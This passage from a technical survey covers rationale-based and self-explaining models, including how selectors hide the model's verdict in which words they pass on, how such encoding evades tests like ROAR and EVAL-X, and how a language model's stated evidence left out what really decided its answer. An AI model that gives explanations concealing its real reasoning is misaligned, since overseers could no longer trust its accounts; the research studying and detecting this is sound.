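| FRESH, scattered words | 87%, 3.23, 3.63 | 65%, 2.60, 2.50 |
| 2016 model, unbroken passage | 88%, 3.39, 4.17 | 57%, 2.90, 3.63 |
| 2016 model, scattered words | 84%, 2.97, 2.90 | 66%, 2.45, 2.19 |
| Random passage | 84%, 3.18, 3.80 | 65%, 2.85, 3.49 |
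| Random scattered words | 65%, 2.09, 2.07 | 58%, 2.56, 2.39 |

On film reviews, FRESH's scattered words did quite well with readers, since words like "dull" and "superb" keep most of their meaning without the rest of the sentence. Questions about a passage usually depend on who did what, which scattered words obscure because they lose the grammar. On MultiRC, readability dropped from 3.68 to 2.50 when the highlight was scattered rather than contiguous. With the same kind of score, however, the predictor's F1 on these two datasets changed by at most .01 between contiguous passages and scattered words. A highlight can therefore work well for the predictor even when people find it very hard to read.

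Jain and colleagues conclude that their highlights are "reasonably plausible". That seems fair for film reviews but generous for MultiRC, where a FRESH passage beat a randomly placed one by four percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 100 examples. The evidence people marked beat both by a wide margin, so the source texts contained what readers needed, but FRESH mostly didn't select it.

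The length of a rationale also affects how well people can use it. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a joint model that selects any requested share of a text. They then asked crowd workers to guess the sentiment of 100 film reviews from the model's highlights. With 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% when the words were chosen at random. Their accuracy kept rising until the highlight covered about 40% of the review. The model had classified all the reviews correctly, so the predictor's mistakes do not explain people's difficulty with the short highlights.

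### New domains and later text

A selector might help on unfamiliar text by discarding whatever is peculiar to that text, or hurt by selecting the wrong words. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models on one kind of review and tested them on two others, which gave 12 pairs of domains. With scaled attention or DeepLift, FRESH did not differ significantly from full-text BERT in five pairs. The joint model of Bastings and colleagues did not differ significantly from its own full-text counterpart in nine, but that counterpart was a recurrent network weaker than BERT. The better FRESH variant scored higher than the joint model in 11 of the 12 pairs. The significance tests compared only five runs per model, so finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that two models perform equally well.

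The average also hides some bad failures. The table shows macro F1, on a scale of 100, for FRESH with scaled attention.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film sentences | Yelp business reviews | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| SST film sentences | IMDB film reviews | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| Yelp business reviews | IMDB film reviews | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| Yelp business reviews | SST film sentences | 86.8 | 59.3 |

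A model trained on Yelp is very accurate on Yelp (94.0 with FRESH), so testing it there would not reveal the problem. The highlights suggest one cause. Given a sentence that calls a film a "painfully funny ode to bad behavior", support models trained on film reviews put weight on "funny", while the one trained on Yelp put most of its weight on "behavior". A full-text classifier that weighted the words this way would still have "funny" in its input. In FRESH, the predictor may not receive that word, in which case it can't correct the selector's mistake.

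Change over time hurt FRESH less. When Zhao and colleagues trained on older texts and tested on later ones, FRESH with scaled attention scored close to full-text BERT on five of six datasets. The exception was X-FACT, a small dataset of claims to be classified by several degrees of truth. On misinformation stories, the highlights also changed over time, from words like "web" and "site" to "video" and "social".

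A harder test is to add misleading text to the input and see whether the selector leaves it out, as a good one should. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tested select-then-predict models this way. The models showed some promise, but their robustness varied considerably with the wording and position of the added text.

### Selecting first with current language models

Large language models can read fragments without special training, which makes the third step of FRESH optional. In *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small selector for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model whose weights they left unchanged. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several passages, the model gave exactly the right answer 55.6% of the time from the full text and 52.5% from the selected spans alone. It reached 60.6% when it received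 the full text with the same kind of spans marked by tags.

Deleting scores eight points lower than marking on this task, which is roughly the loss from guaranteeing exclusion, although some of the gap might disappear if the language model were retrained on fragments. Deletion helped with long shopping histories, where most entries are irrelevant to the next purchase. The right product appeared among ten suggestions in 2.74% of cases with deletion, compared with 2.26% for the full history and 2.88% for the marked one.

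Many systems skip the selector and ask a language model to quote its evidence. This gives up the exclusion guarantee, and the model may also misquote the source. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), two language models made predictions about clinical trials from the trial protocols, and 16 to 19% of the passages they quoted could not be found in the protocols. FRESH cannot make this error because it copies its highlights from the input. Signé (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gets nearly the same assurance by restricting a language model to continuous spans of the source documents while it is quoting. This ensures that the wording of a quotation is accurate, but not that the model based its answer on it.

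Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) come closer to select-then-predict in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, remove from the input every concept that the explanation did not cite as an influence on the answer, and ask again. Across two datasets and several model families, this made explanations more faithful than prompting alone did, without access to the model's weights. The second answer can't draw directly on the removed concepts, but it may still depend on one that the remaining text implies, as a first name can imply a person's sex.

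## Tests for hidden messages in selected words

Deleting words from the predictor's input gives little protection if the choice of the remaining words reveals the verdict. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, constructed a model to show how far this can go. It would process the book-holder review in three steps:

1. An ordinary black-box classifier reads all 17 words and decides "positive".
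2. The selector receives this verdict. It passes on the first word of the text for "positive" and the first two words for "negative", so here it passes on "sturdy".
3. The predictor has learned from such highlights that one word means "positive" and two words mean "negative". It outputs "positive".

The exclusion guarantee holds, because the predictor never received the words about the price or the clamps. But those words may have strongly influenced step 1, and the highlight doesn't show whether they did. If someone changed the highlight from "sturdy" to "flimsy", the predictor would still output "positive". The model is also as accurate as the black-box classifier, so comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

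A reader would soon become suspicious of highlights like "sturdy, and". In a second version, the selector therefore passes on the three most positive words when the classifier decides "positive" and the three most negative words when it decides "negative". These highlights look sensible, although the black box still makes the decision. One could train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selector. The result would have the same two stages as the 2016 beer-review model, and its structure would not show that the first stage makes the decision. The complement predictor would not rule this out either, because the selector can pass on the cue along with real evidence.

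Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training can even favour such codes. Suppose the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many input features (words or pixels) as classes. The selector can then reserve one feature for each class and pass on only the feature for the input's class. If training penalises longer selections, the best solution never selects more than one feature. In their experiment, a jointly trained pair called L2X identified handwritten digits 96.0% of the time when it could select only one pixel from each image. The position of that pixel can distinguish ten digits, though its brightness alone can't.

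### Predicting the decision from the mask

If the pattern of selected words encodes the model's decision, another network should be able to predict that decision from the pattern alone. Jacovi and Goldberg tested this by training a small recurrent network on the masks, without the words. The table shows how often this network predicted the original model's decision, in percent.

| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
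|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews, four news topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Elec, electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference, medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News, 20 discussion topics | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

On the sentiment tasks, the masks of the jointly trained models reveal more than those of the separately trained FRESH, as one would expect if joint training encourages codes. But the FRESH masks also reveal more than chance, and on the last two datasets they reveal more than the joint model's masks.

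Scoring above chance is rather weak evidence of a hidden message here. A mask is as long as its text, so the network could also learn that texts on some topics tend to be longer. The positions of the selected words can also hint at the label when the selector isn't hiding a message, for instance if negative reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end.

In a further experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the model's decision from the length of each highlight and its counts of capital letters, commas, full stops, dashes and a few other marks. This experiment has a better baseline, which is predictions from the same counts for the full text. On IMDB, accuracy was 51.2% with the full-text counts and 57.8% with the counts from the 2016 model's highlights. On AGNews, it rose from 41.4% to 46.8% for the 2016 model and 47.7% for Bastings and colleagues' model. For FRESH, the gains on these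 two datasets were only one or two points.

Selection thus adds some information that no reader would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that neither experiment shows that the predictor uses it. They conclude only that nothing in the design guarantees that the predictor ignores it. A more direct test would be to change the highlighted words while keeping their number and positions. If the predictor relies on that pattern, its output would stay the same.

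### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The mask itself may encode the verdict, as in the one-word and two-word code, or the selector may use an arbitrary mapping from words to verdicts. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives a small example of such a mapping, in which selecting the word "The" signals a negation. The absence of evidence can also be a signal. If the selector always passes on praise when it finds some, the predictor can treat any highlight without praise as negative. *Hide&Seek* (2026) describes a similar trick in which the selector leaves out a measurement whenever its value falls in a certain range, so the gap reveals the range.

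A dominant selector also decides first, but it doesn't need a code. In the film review about Iran, the selector decides on "negative" because of the word "Iran" and passes on "disappointed". Suppose "disappointed" occurs in 100 negative and 80 positive reviews, because people also write "not disappointed". A review containing the word is then only 56% likely to be negative. But if the selector passes the word on only after deciding on "negative", and that decision is right 90% of the time, then 90% of the reviews for which the predictor receives the word are negative. The predictor learns to treat the word as strong evidence of a negative review, although most of that strength comes from the selector's hidden decision.

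The predictor in this example uses "disappointed" much as a reader would expect, so counting punctuation or inspecting masks may reveal nothing. Making highlights more plausible doesn't help either, since "disappointed" is already a plausible reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute both failures to a gap between what the model does and what people assume it does. Readers may assume that a highlight is a summary, made before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or that it is evidence, picked afterwards to support a decision already made. An explanation has aligned faithfulness if it correctly describes the steps that led to the decision and the model is constrained to carry out those steps as readers assume. The select-then-predict design cannot guarantee that either assumption holds. A selector trained on the verdicts may have already made the decision, so its highlight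 may not be a neutral summary. The highlight is not evidence for an earlier decision either, because the design officially makes no decision until the predictor has received the highlight.

### Deciding first and checking the highlight afterwards

Their proposed fix, predict-select-verify, makes the early decision an explicit step. The predictor reads the full text and decides, the selector picks a highlight, and the predictor then classifies the highlight alone. The system accepts the highlight only if the two decisions match. Readers can then treat it as sufficient evidence for the decision. Because the decision comes from the full text, accuracy doesn't fall and the selector can't influence the decision.

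The repair loses the exclusion guarantee, since every word may have affected the decision. The check is also easy to pass, because many highlights will lead to the right verdict, including a single word such as "nice", which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as trivial evidence.

To get more useful highlights, they let the user ask why the model chose one class rather than another. Suppose the model classifies the book-holder review as positive and a customer thinks that "expensive" and "clamps come off" should make it negative. The system first classifies these words alone. If the result is "positive", the model doesn't treat them as evidence for a negative verdict, and the customer has grounds for complaint. If it is "negative", the system searches for the shortest highlight that contains the customer's words and turns the verdict back to "positive":

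*h*_c = the shortest highlight that contains *h* plus at least one more word, such that *p*(*h*_c ⊙ *x*) = *c*

Here *h* is the customer's highlight, *c* is the original decision and *p* is the predictor. If the answer is "sturdy … expensive … clamps come off", the customer learns that "sturdy" outweighed the complaints.

An automatic version starts from the longest highlight for which the model predicts the other class. Jacovi and Goldberg applied it to a business story about a fault in Siemens phones, which their model had misclassified as science and technology. Without the headline, the model would have classified the story correctly. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline restored the error. A developer could use this result to investigate the error, and a highlight from an ordinary selector would not have provided it.

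Zheng and colleagues object that the procedure runs the model on text with words missing, which is unlike ordinary text and may produce arbitrary results. Jacovi and Goldberg had anticipated part of this problem. They used BERT, which is first trained on partly masked text, and added randomly highlighted texts to its later training. This should reduce the problem but doesn't show that the model handles every fragment sensibly.

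The deeper disagreement is about whether the highlight should come before or after the decision. Zheng and colleagues want it to come first, from a selector that collects the relevant evidence for every class without favouring one. A highlight picked afterwards can support a verdict but doesn't make the full-text decision any less opaque. They argue that an explanation should also make clear how it arose from the input. An image classifier condenses a picture into a list of numbers before deciding, but few people would call that list an explanation if a black-box network produced it. Zheng and colleagues see no reason to treat a highlight from a black-box selector differently just because it consists of words.

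This objection is sound, but current selectors don't meet the standard it sets. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a selector with no access to the final task could serve as a real summariser, but they add that such a selector is hard to build and that they knew of none.

### Small edits that change the highlight

Someone who understands a selector should be able to predict how it responds to a small edit. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained the 2016 model and Bastings and colleagues' model on film-review sentences with five sentiment grades. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. They used BERT to generate 30 words that would fit the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to filter out those with a different meaning. "Piece of action moviemaking", for example, became "slice of action moviemaking". Human judges checked 100 edits and found that 91 preserved the sentiment.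 In all 91, they thought the original highlight still supported the verdict.

When an edit left the model's verdict unchanged, the highlight still changed in 33.5% of cases for Bastings and colleagues' model and 22.6% for the 2016 model. Most of these changes involved only one word. In the 2016 model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word. In Bastings and colleagues' model, more than 70% were elsewhere in the sentence, often five or more words away.

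The higher figure may partly reflect the counting method, since Zheng and colleagues counted any mask value above zero as selected. In Bastings and colleagues' model, even a tiny change from zero therefore counts as a changed highlight. Instability also doesn't prove that there is a hidden message, because a selector may switch between two equally good pieces of evidence. But instability makes the highlight a poor guide to what mattered, and a predictor could use the unexplained changes as cues.

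In the user study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of highlights before and after an edit. They then answered 20 questions, each asking which of two pairs of highlights came from the model. They got 45 of 80 answers right, when guessing would give about 40. The study was very small and the differences between the pairs were subtle, so it shows little about how well people understand a selector's main tendencies. It does suggest that people can't learn from ten examples how these selectors respond to small edits.

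### Giving the highlights to another predictor

A code works only between a selector and a predictor that share it. Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, turned this into a measure:

degree of unfaithfulness = accuracy of the model's own predictor on its highlights − accuracy of an independent predictor on the same highlights

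The independent predictor has never trained with the selector. It should do about as well as the model's own predictor if the highlights contain ordinary evidence, and much worse if they contain a private code.

Holvoet tested this on FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a passage from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. BERT was right 92% of the time on the test set when given both texts, but only 56% when trained and tested on the passages alone. Holvoet then trained a select-then-predict model with a penalty for every word of the claim that the selector passed on. In the best runs, the selector passed on none of the claim, yet the predictor was right 80% of the time when it received 10% of the text and 78% when it received 20%.

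This is strong evidence of a hidden message, because the predictor received only fragments of the passage yet was more accurate than the BERT model, which had the whole passage and scored 56%. The extra accuracy must come from which words the selector chose. For a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua, the highlight consisted almost entirely of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesian", repeated several times, and the predictor correctly output "supports".

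The penalty pushed the model towards a code, but some models developed one without it. Holvoet trained seven ordinary models at each highlight length, changing only the random starting values. The models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, and some that selected only 2 to 4% still reached 75 to 77% accuracy on the test set.

To fix this, Holvoet added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the two predictors' outputs on the same highlight. The table shows the run with the highest validation accuracy for each setting.

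| Training | Text selected | Claim selected | Own predictor | Independent predictor | Degree of unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 90% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary | 20% | 93% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Penalty on claim words | 10% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Penalty on claim words | 20% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Penalty on disagreement | 10% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
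| Penalty on disagreement | 20% | 78% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

Ordinary models look fine in their best runs but worse on average. Their degree of unfaithfulness averaged 0.21 with short highlights and 0.11 with longer ones. The penalty on disagreement lowered these averages to 0.08 and 0.03. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new loss targets nearly the same quantity as the measure. The share of the claim selected is more independent evidence. With the penalty, it never fell below 60%.

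Holvoet's independent predictor was trained on full texts, so it may fail on a highlight simply because the highlight is a fragment. Jethani and colleagues avoid this problem by training their independent predictor, EVAL-X, on random selections from the input, so it learns to classify fragments but can't learn a selector's code. L2X's own predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from the single pixels L2X selected, but EVAL-X identified only 11.4% from the same pixels, about the level of chance.

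They also used random selections to train the predictor inside a two-stage model, so that the selector had to find pixels that were informative in themselves. This model, REAL-X, reached 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. On 50 chest x-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

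### Evidence that leaves out the reason for choosing it

A selector can pass on real evidence but omit something important. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, which indicates heart damage, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more informative. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the more informative image, then pass on only that image. The predictor can then infer the test result from the type of image, but a doctor looking at the highlighted image would not know that the blood test mattered.

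Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers this case as well as the cruder codes. An explanation is encoding if the fact that the selector chose these features says more about the label than the features' values do:

P(label | values, and the selector chose these features) ≠ P(label | values)

Their example has three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. When *c* is 1, the label equals *a* 90% of the time, and when *c* is 0, it equals *b* 90% of the time. The selector shows *a* in the first case and *b* in the second, and never shows *c*. Someone who knows only that *a* is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. Someone who also knows that the selector selected *a* can infer that *c* is 1, and should raise this by 20 points, to 90%.

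Puli and colleagues use this example to show that a common test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), fails. ROAR deletes the highlighted features and trains a new model on the rest. The highlight gets the top score if the new model does no better than chance. In this example, the remaining bits carry no information about the label once the relevant one is deleted, so the encoding selector gets the top score. It would also pass a check by the complement predictor, which relies on the same reasoning.

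EVAL-X does better, because only a non-encoding explanation can reach its best possible score. But that score may be unattainable when the highlight has to be short. If the selector may show only one bit, always showing *c* doesn't encode anything but is useless, and EVAL-X scores the encoding selector higher. REAL-X has the same problem. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. REAL-X could select only one patch, and for every image it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. No single patch could have shown both, so the length limit is partly responsible.

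Hsia and colleagues found another way to evade EVAL-X. On film reviews, they built highlights from the model's verdict and the words most associated with that verdict, without any further access to the model. EVAL-X failed to flag these highlights at any length from 10 to 100 words. Their method resembles Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector, which picks positive words after a positive decision.

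Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for the information that the choice adds. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation is mathematically guaranteed to score below every non-encoding one. In practice, though, other networks have to estimate the score and the penalty, and their errors can change the ranking.

The researchers applied STRIPE-X to the language model Llama 3, using short texts that describe a day and a film with one adjective each. Each text ends with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the film's sentiment and for all the words on which it had based its answer. Despite this direct request, in more than 70% of cases the model gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied. These explanations scored −2.78 on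 STRIPE-X, well below the threshold of −0.69 that marks encoding.

### Adding words back to the highlight

A more recent test needs no second predictor. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied two-stage models for graphs, which are sets of items connected by links, such as atoms in a molecule or words in a sentence. They added one comma and one full stop to every film review in a dataset, so neither mark's presence indicated the verdict. They trained three models to classify the reviews while highlighting only the punctuation mark assigned to each verdict. Accuracy was 82 to 83%, compared with 83 to 84% after ordinary training. Two models learned to produce almost exactly the assigned highlights, but the third was less reliable on the test reviews.

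The usual sufficiency test can easily miss this code because here it reruns the whole system on the highlight alone. If the highlight is just a comma, the selector has nothing else to choose, so the predictor receives the same comma and gives the same verdict. Azzolin and colleagues' Extension Sufficiency Test keeps the highlight, adds back different combinations of the other words, and rejects the highlight as insufficient if any combination changes the verdict. With 50 combinations per review, it rejected 49 to 62% of the planted highlights, while the usual test rejected 8 to 51%.

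They also ran the test on models that had received no instruction to hide anything. All three classified the film reviews about equally well, but their highlights were very different:

| Model | Accuracy | What it highlighted | Rejected by the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, limited to 10% of the review | 82.5% | often punctuation and function words | 49.5% |
| SMGNN | 83.0% | emotional words | 4.3% |
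| GSAT | 84.0% | the whole review | 0.0% |

GSAT's perfect result is uninformative because its highlights contain the whole review, which leaves nothing to add back. The test can also reject a highlight with no hidden message when an odd combination of words confuses the model. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect highlights that mix real evidence with irrelevant words, so a selector could pass by including a hidden cue along with all the relevant words.

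## Self-explaining neural networks: weighted sums of learned concepts

A highlight shows which words the predictor received, but not how it used them. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) presents a model that decides by adding up a few weighted scores, so that a person can check the last step by hand.

### Coefficients that depend on the input

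They start from a linear model:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ

Each *x* is an input feature and each *θ* is its coefficient. People can understand such a model because they recognise the features, the coefficients give the direction and strength of each feature's effect, and the contributions add up. The toy predictor for the book-holder review, with its triple weight on sturdiness, was a linear model. But its coefficients are the same for every product, even though sturdiness matters much more for a book holder than for a bookmark.

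Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore let a neural network read each input and set the coefficients for it. They also replace raw features with concept scores, because a single pixel means nothing to a person:

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

One network computes the *k* concept scores *h*(*x*), and another computes the coefficients *θ*(*x*). The explanation is the list of scores and coefficients. When there are several classes, each has its own coefficients, and the model predicts the class with the highest weighted sum.

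Suppose the input is a handwritten 7 and the model has three concepts:

| Concept | Score | Coefficient for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Coefficient for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.70 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Shape like a curly 2 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 | −1.0 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 2.20 | | 1.65 |

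The model outputs "7", mostly because of the diagonal stroke. Removing that concept by setting its coefficients to zero changes the totals to −0.50 and 0.30, and the output to "2".

### The stability penalty

An exact sum is not enough to explain a score, because any black-box model's score can be rewritten as a weighted sum of concepts. If a model gives "7" a score of 2.20, one can give the diagonal stroke a coefficient of 2.44 and the other concepts zero. For a nearly identical image, one could instead give the closed loop a coefficient of 22 and the other concepts zero. Both sums are correct, but neither explains how the model reached its score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without a further constraint their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

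The constraint is that the coefficients should stay nearly constant for similar inputs. A coefficient of 3.0 then has its usual meaning: if the diagonal score rises by 0.01, the total rises by 0.03. During training, a penalty measures how far the model departs from this:

penalty = ‖slope of f(x) − θ(x) × slope of h(x)‖

The slopes describe how *f* and *h* change when the pixels change slightly. A change in the total can come from the concept scores or from the coefficients, and the subtraction leaves only the part that comes from the coefficients. Suppose darkening a pixel raises the diagonal score by 0.01, leaves the other scores unchanged and raises the total by 0.05. With a coefficient of 3, the diagonal score accounts for 0.03 of that rise, so changes in the coefficients must account for the other 0.02. Training multiplies this penalty by λ, which sets how much stability counts, and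 adds the result to the classification error.

The penalty is only a proxy, because it measures the net effect of changes in the coefficients. If the coefficient for the diagonal rises by 0.2 while the one for the curly 2 falls by 0.9, their effects on the total cancel (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.9), and the penalty is zero even though the explanation has changed.

In a companion paper, *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the same researchers showed why they cared about stability. When they slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff, the classifier's confidence moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which shows the pixels the output is most sensitive to, looked very different. They concede that an unstable explanation may be accurate if the model itself is unstable. This is less of a worry for a self-explaining network, because the penalty changes the model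 itself as well as smoothing the explanation.

### Concepts without names

Nobody labels the concepts in advance. The network that computes them is the first half of an autoencoder, which compresses the image into a few numbers, the concept scores, and then rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. The training loss includes the rebuilding error, so the scores have to preserve information about the image and not only about the answer. Another penalty favors using few concepts for each image.

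The result is a set of numbered scores. To find out what concept 3 stands for, a person looks at the training images that score highest on it. In the digit model, these images mostly contained diagonal strokes, which are typical of 7s. The highest-scoring images for concept 4 were mostly stylised 2s.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the concepts mainly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The model mistook one deer for a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". The explanation helps find the error, but the concepts seem far from those a person would use to recognise a deer.

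### Results on digits, risk scores and photographs

The weighted sum did not lower accuracy much on these small tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the penalty at its strongest setting, λ = 1. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants and the risk scores a commercial tool gave them. The model's accuracy on it was 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.56%, which the researchers considered normal for a network of that size.

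On COMPAS and a breast-cancer dataset, a larger λ generally made the coefficients more stable but the predictions somewhat less accurate. Sometimes the penalty raised accuracy, probably because it also limits overfitting. For two COMPAS defendants whose records differed only in race, the explanations were more similar when the model was trained with the penalty.

However, two of the evaluations favour the design. To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed one concept at a time and checked whether the drop in the model's confidence matched that concept's relevance. A weighted sum almost guarantees this, because removing the diagonal stroke lowers the total for "7" by exactly its contribution of 2.70. The test therefore checks only the arithmetic and doesn't show whether the concept means "diagonal stroke".

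To test stability, they searched near each input *x* for the input *x*′ that gives the largest value of:

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Self-explaining networks did much better on this measure than methods that explain a finished model. But the concept scores appear only in the denominator, so a small change to the input that scrambles them makes the ratio smaller and the model look more stable. When the concepts are learned, the measure therefore doesn't test whether the concept scores, which are half of the explanation, are stable. This isn't a problem for COMPAS, where the concepts are just the raw features.

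### Changing the concepts but not the answer

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the untested half. They trained a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code. For each image, they picked a target image of a different digit and searched for small pixel changes that would minimise:

distance between the two images' concept scores + weight × classification error on the original digit

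No pixel could change by more than 0.3. In the main example, an altered 9 had concept scores close to those of a 2, but the model still classified it as a 9. Across the test set, the distance in concept scores between an altered image and an image of another digit was typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

The coefficients hardly changed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the network that sets them to respond to the 2-like features as well. This may be the most revealing result, because nearly the same concept scores gave "2" with the target's coefficients and "9" with the altered image's. The coefficients therefore determined the answer, and they come from a network that reads the whole image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had deliberately given this network more capacity than the concept encoder. It can recognise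 the 9 by itself and then set coefficients that make "9" win, much as a dominant selector settles on an answer before picking its words. Although the final sum uses only scores and coefficients, the coefficients can carry any information from the image.

Fixing the coefficients does not solve the problem. The researchers also attacked PrototypeDL, a model that compares each image with 15 learned example digits. It applies the same coefficients to the distances every time, so it is perfectly stable by the ratio above. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was closest to an example of a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, it was closest to an example of a 0, at 0.94, but the model still classified it as a 2.

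These attacks require someone to tamper with the image, and the weighted sum stays correct. But they can change an explanation drastically without changing the answer, which the stability penalty was meant to prevent. The researchers suggest requiring the concept scores to be stable too, or training on attacked images.

### Do the concepts match human ones?

Looking at example images helps only if the learned concepts resemble ones that people use. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues checked this on knee x-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They trained a self-explaining network with ten concepts to grade arthritis, replacing its small networks with larger ones. They then used linear probes, which are simple models, to try to predict ten clinical features from the network's internal numbers. Radiologists had scored these features, which included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

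| Source of the clinical scores | Average error |
|---|---|
| Probe on the self-explaining network | 0.676 |
| Probe on a standard network | 0.680 |
| Models trained on the radiologists' scores | 0.527–0.543 |

Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1, so both probes found some relevant information. But the error was no lower for the self-explaining network than for the standard one. The comparison favoured the standard network, because its probe could use the best of several layers, most of them much larger than the ten numbers available to the other probe. However, a probe can blend all ten concepts, so even a low error would not show that any one of them stood for bone spurs.

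In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) paired individual learned concepts with human labels. The self-explaining network's F1 score was 0.61 on a task about odd and even digits and 0.41 on bird photographs.

A model can be accurate without learning human concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, give an example in which a model receives pictures of two digits and must say whether their sum is odd. In every training pair, both digits are even, both are odd, or an odd digit comes before an even one. A model could score each digit 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtract the second score from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair without the model learning to tell a 3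 from a 7, but it fails whenever an even digit comes before an odd one. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a task can have exponentially many such shortcuts, and that training on correct answers does not generally rule them out. An autoencoder also trains the concepts to preserve the image, but concepts no person would recognise can do that.

### Successors

Some researchers still use the 2018 method with few changes. One example is *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025). Another is *ECG-IMN* (2026), in which a deep network generates a separate linear model for each heart recording. The strongest successors change what the concepts contain, what each term may depend on, or how the network computes its coefficients.

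De Santis and colleagues' model marks each concept as present or absent and describes it in more detail with a list of numbers, from which it computes the concept's coefficients. The concepts matched human labels with F1 scores of 0.88 on the digit task and 0.55 on birds, and the model's accuracy was within one or two percentage points of a black-box model's. But the extra detail can affect a prediction without appearing in the explanation. De Santis and colleagues suggest, for example, that the list for "vehicle" might include colour and size, which could then change the coefficients.

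*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) restricts each term to a part of the input. The model picks up to 20 groups of image patches, each group covering 20% of the picture, then classifies each group separately and adds up the weighted results. The exclusion guarantee therefore holds for each group's prediction, but not for the weights or the choice of groups.

They also prove that separate contributions from single features are not enough. Suppose a picture counts as a bicycle only if both wheels are visible. Each wheel alone should contribute 0 and both together should contribute 1. Adding one fixed number per wheel can't produce this result, but assigning a contribution of 1 to a group containing both wheels can.

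On ImageNet-S, a set of everyday photographs, the error was 26.7%, compared with 53.7% for FRESH, which keeps a single group, and 9.7% for the unrestricted model. You and colleagues also tried to predict the class from the shapes of the groups alone and did no better than chance, so they found no sign that the masks encoded the class.

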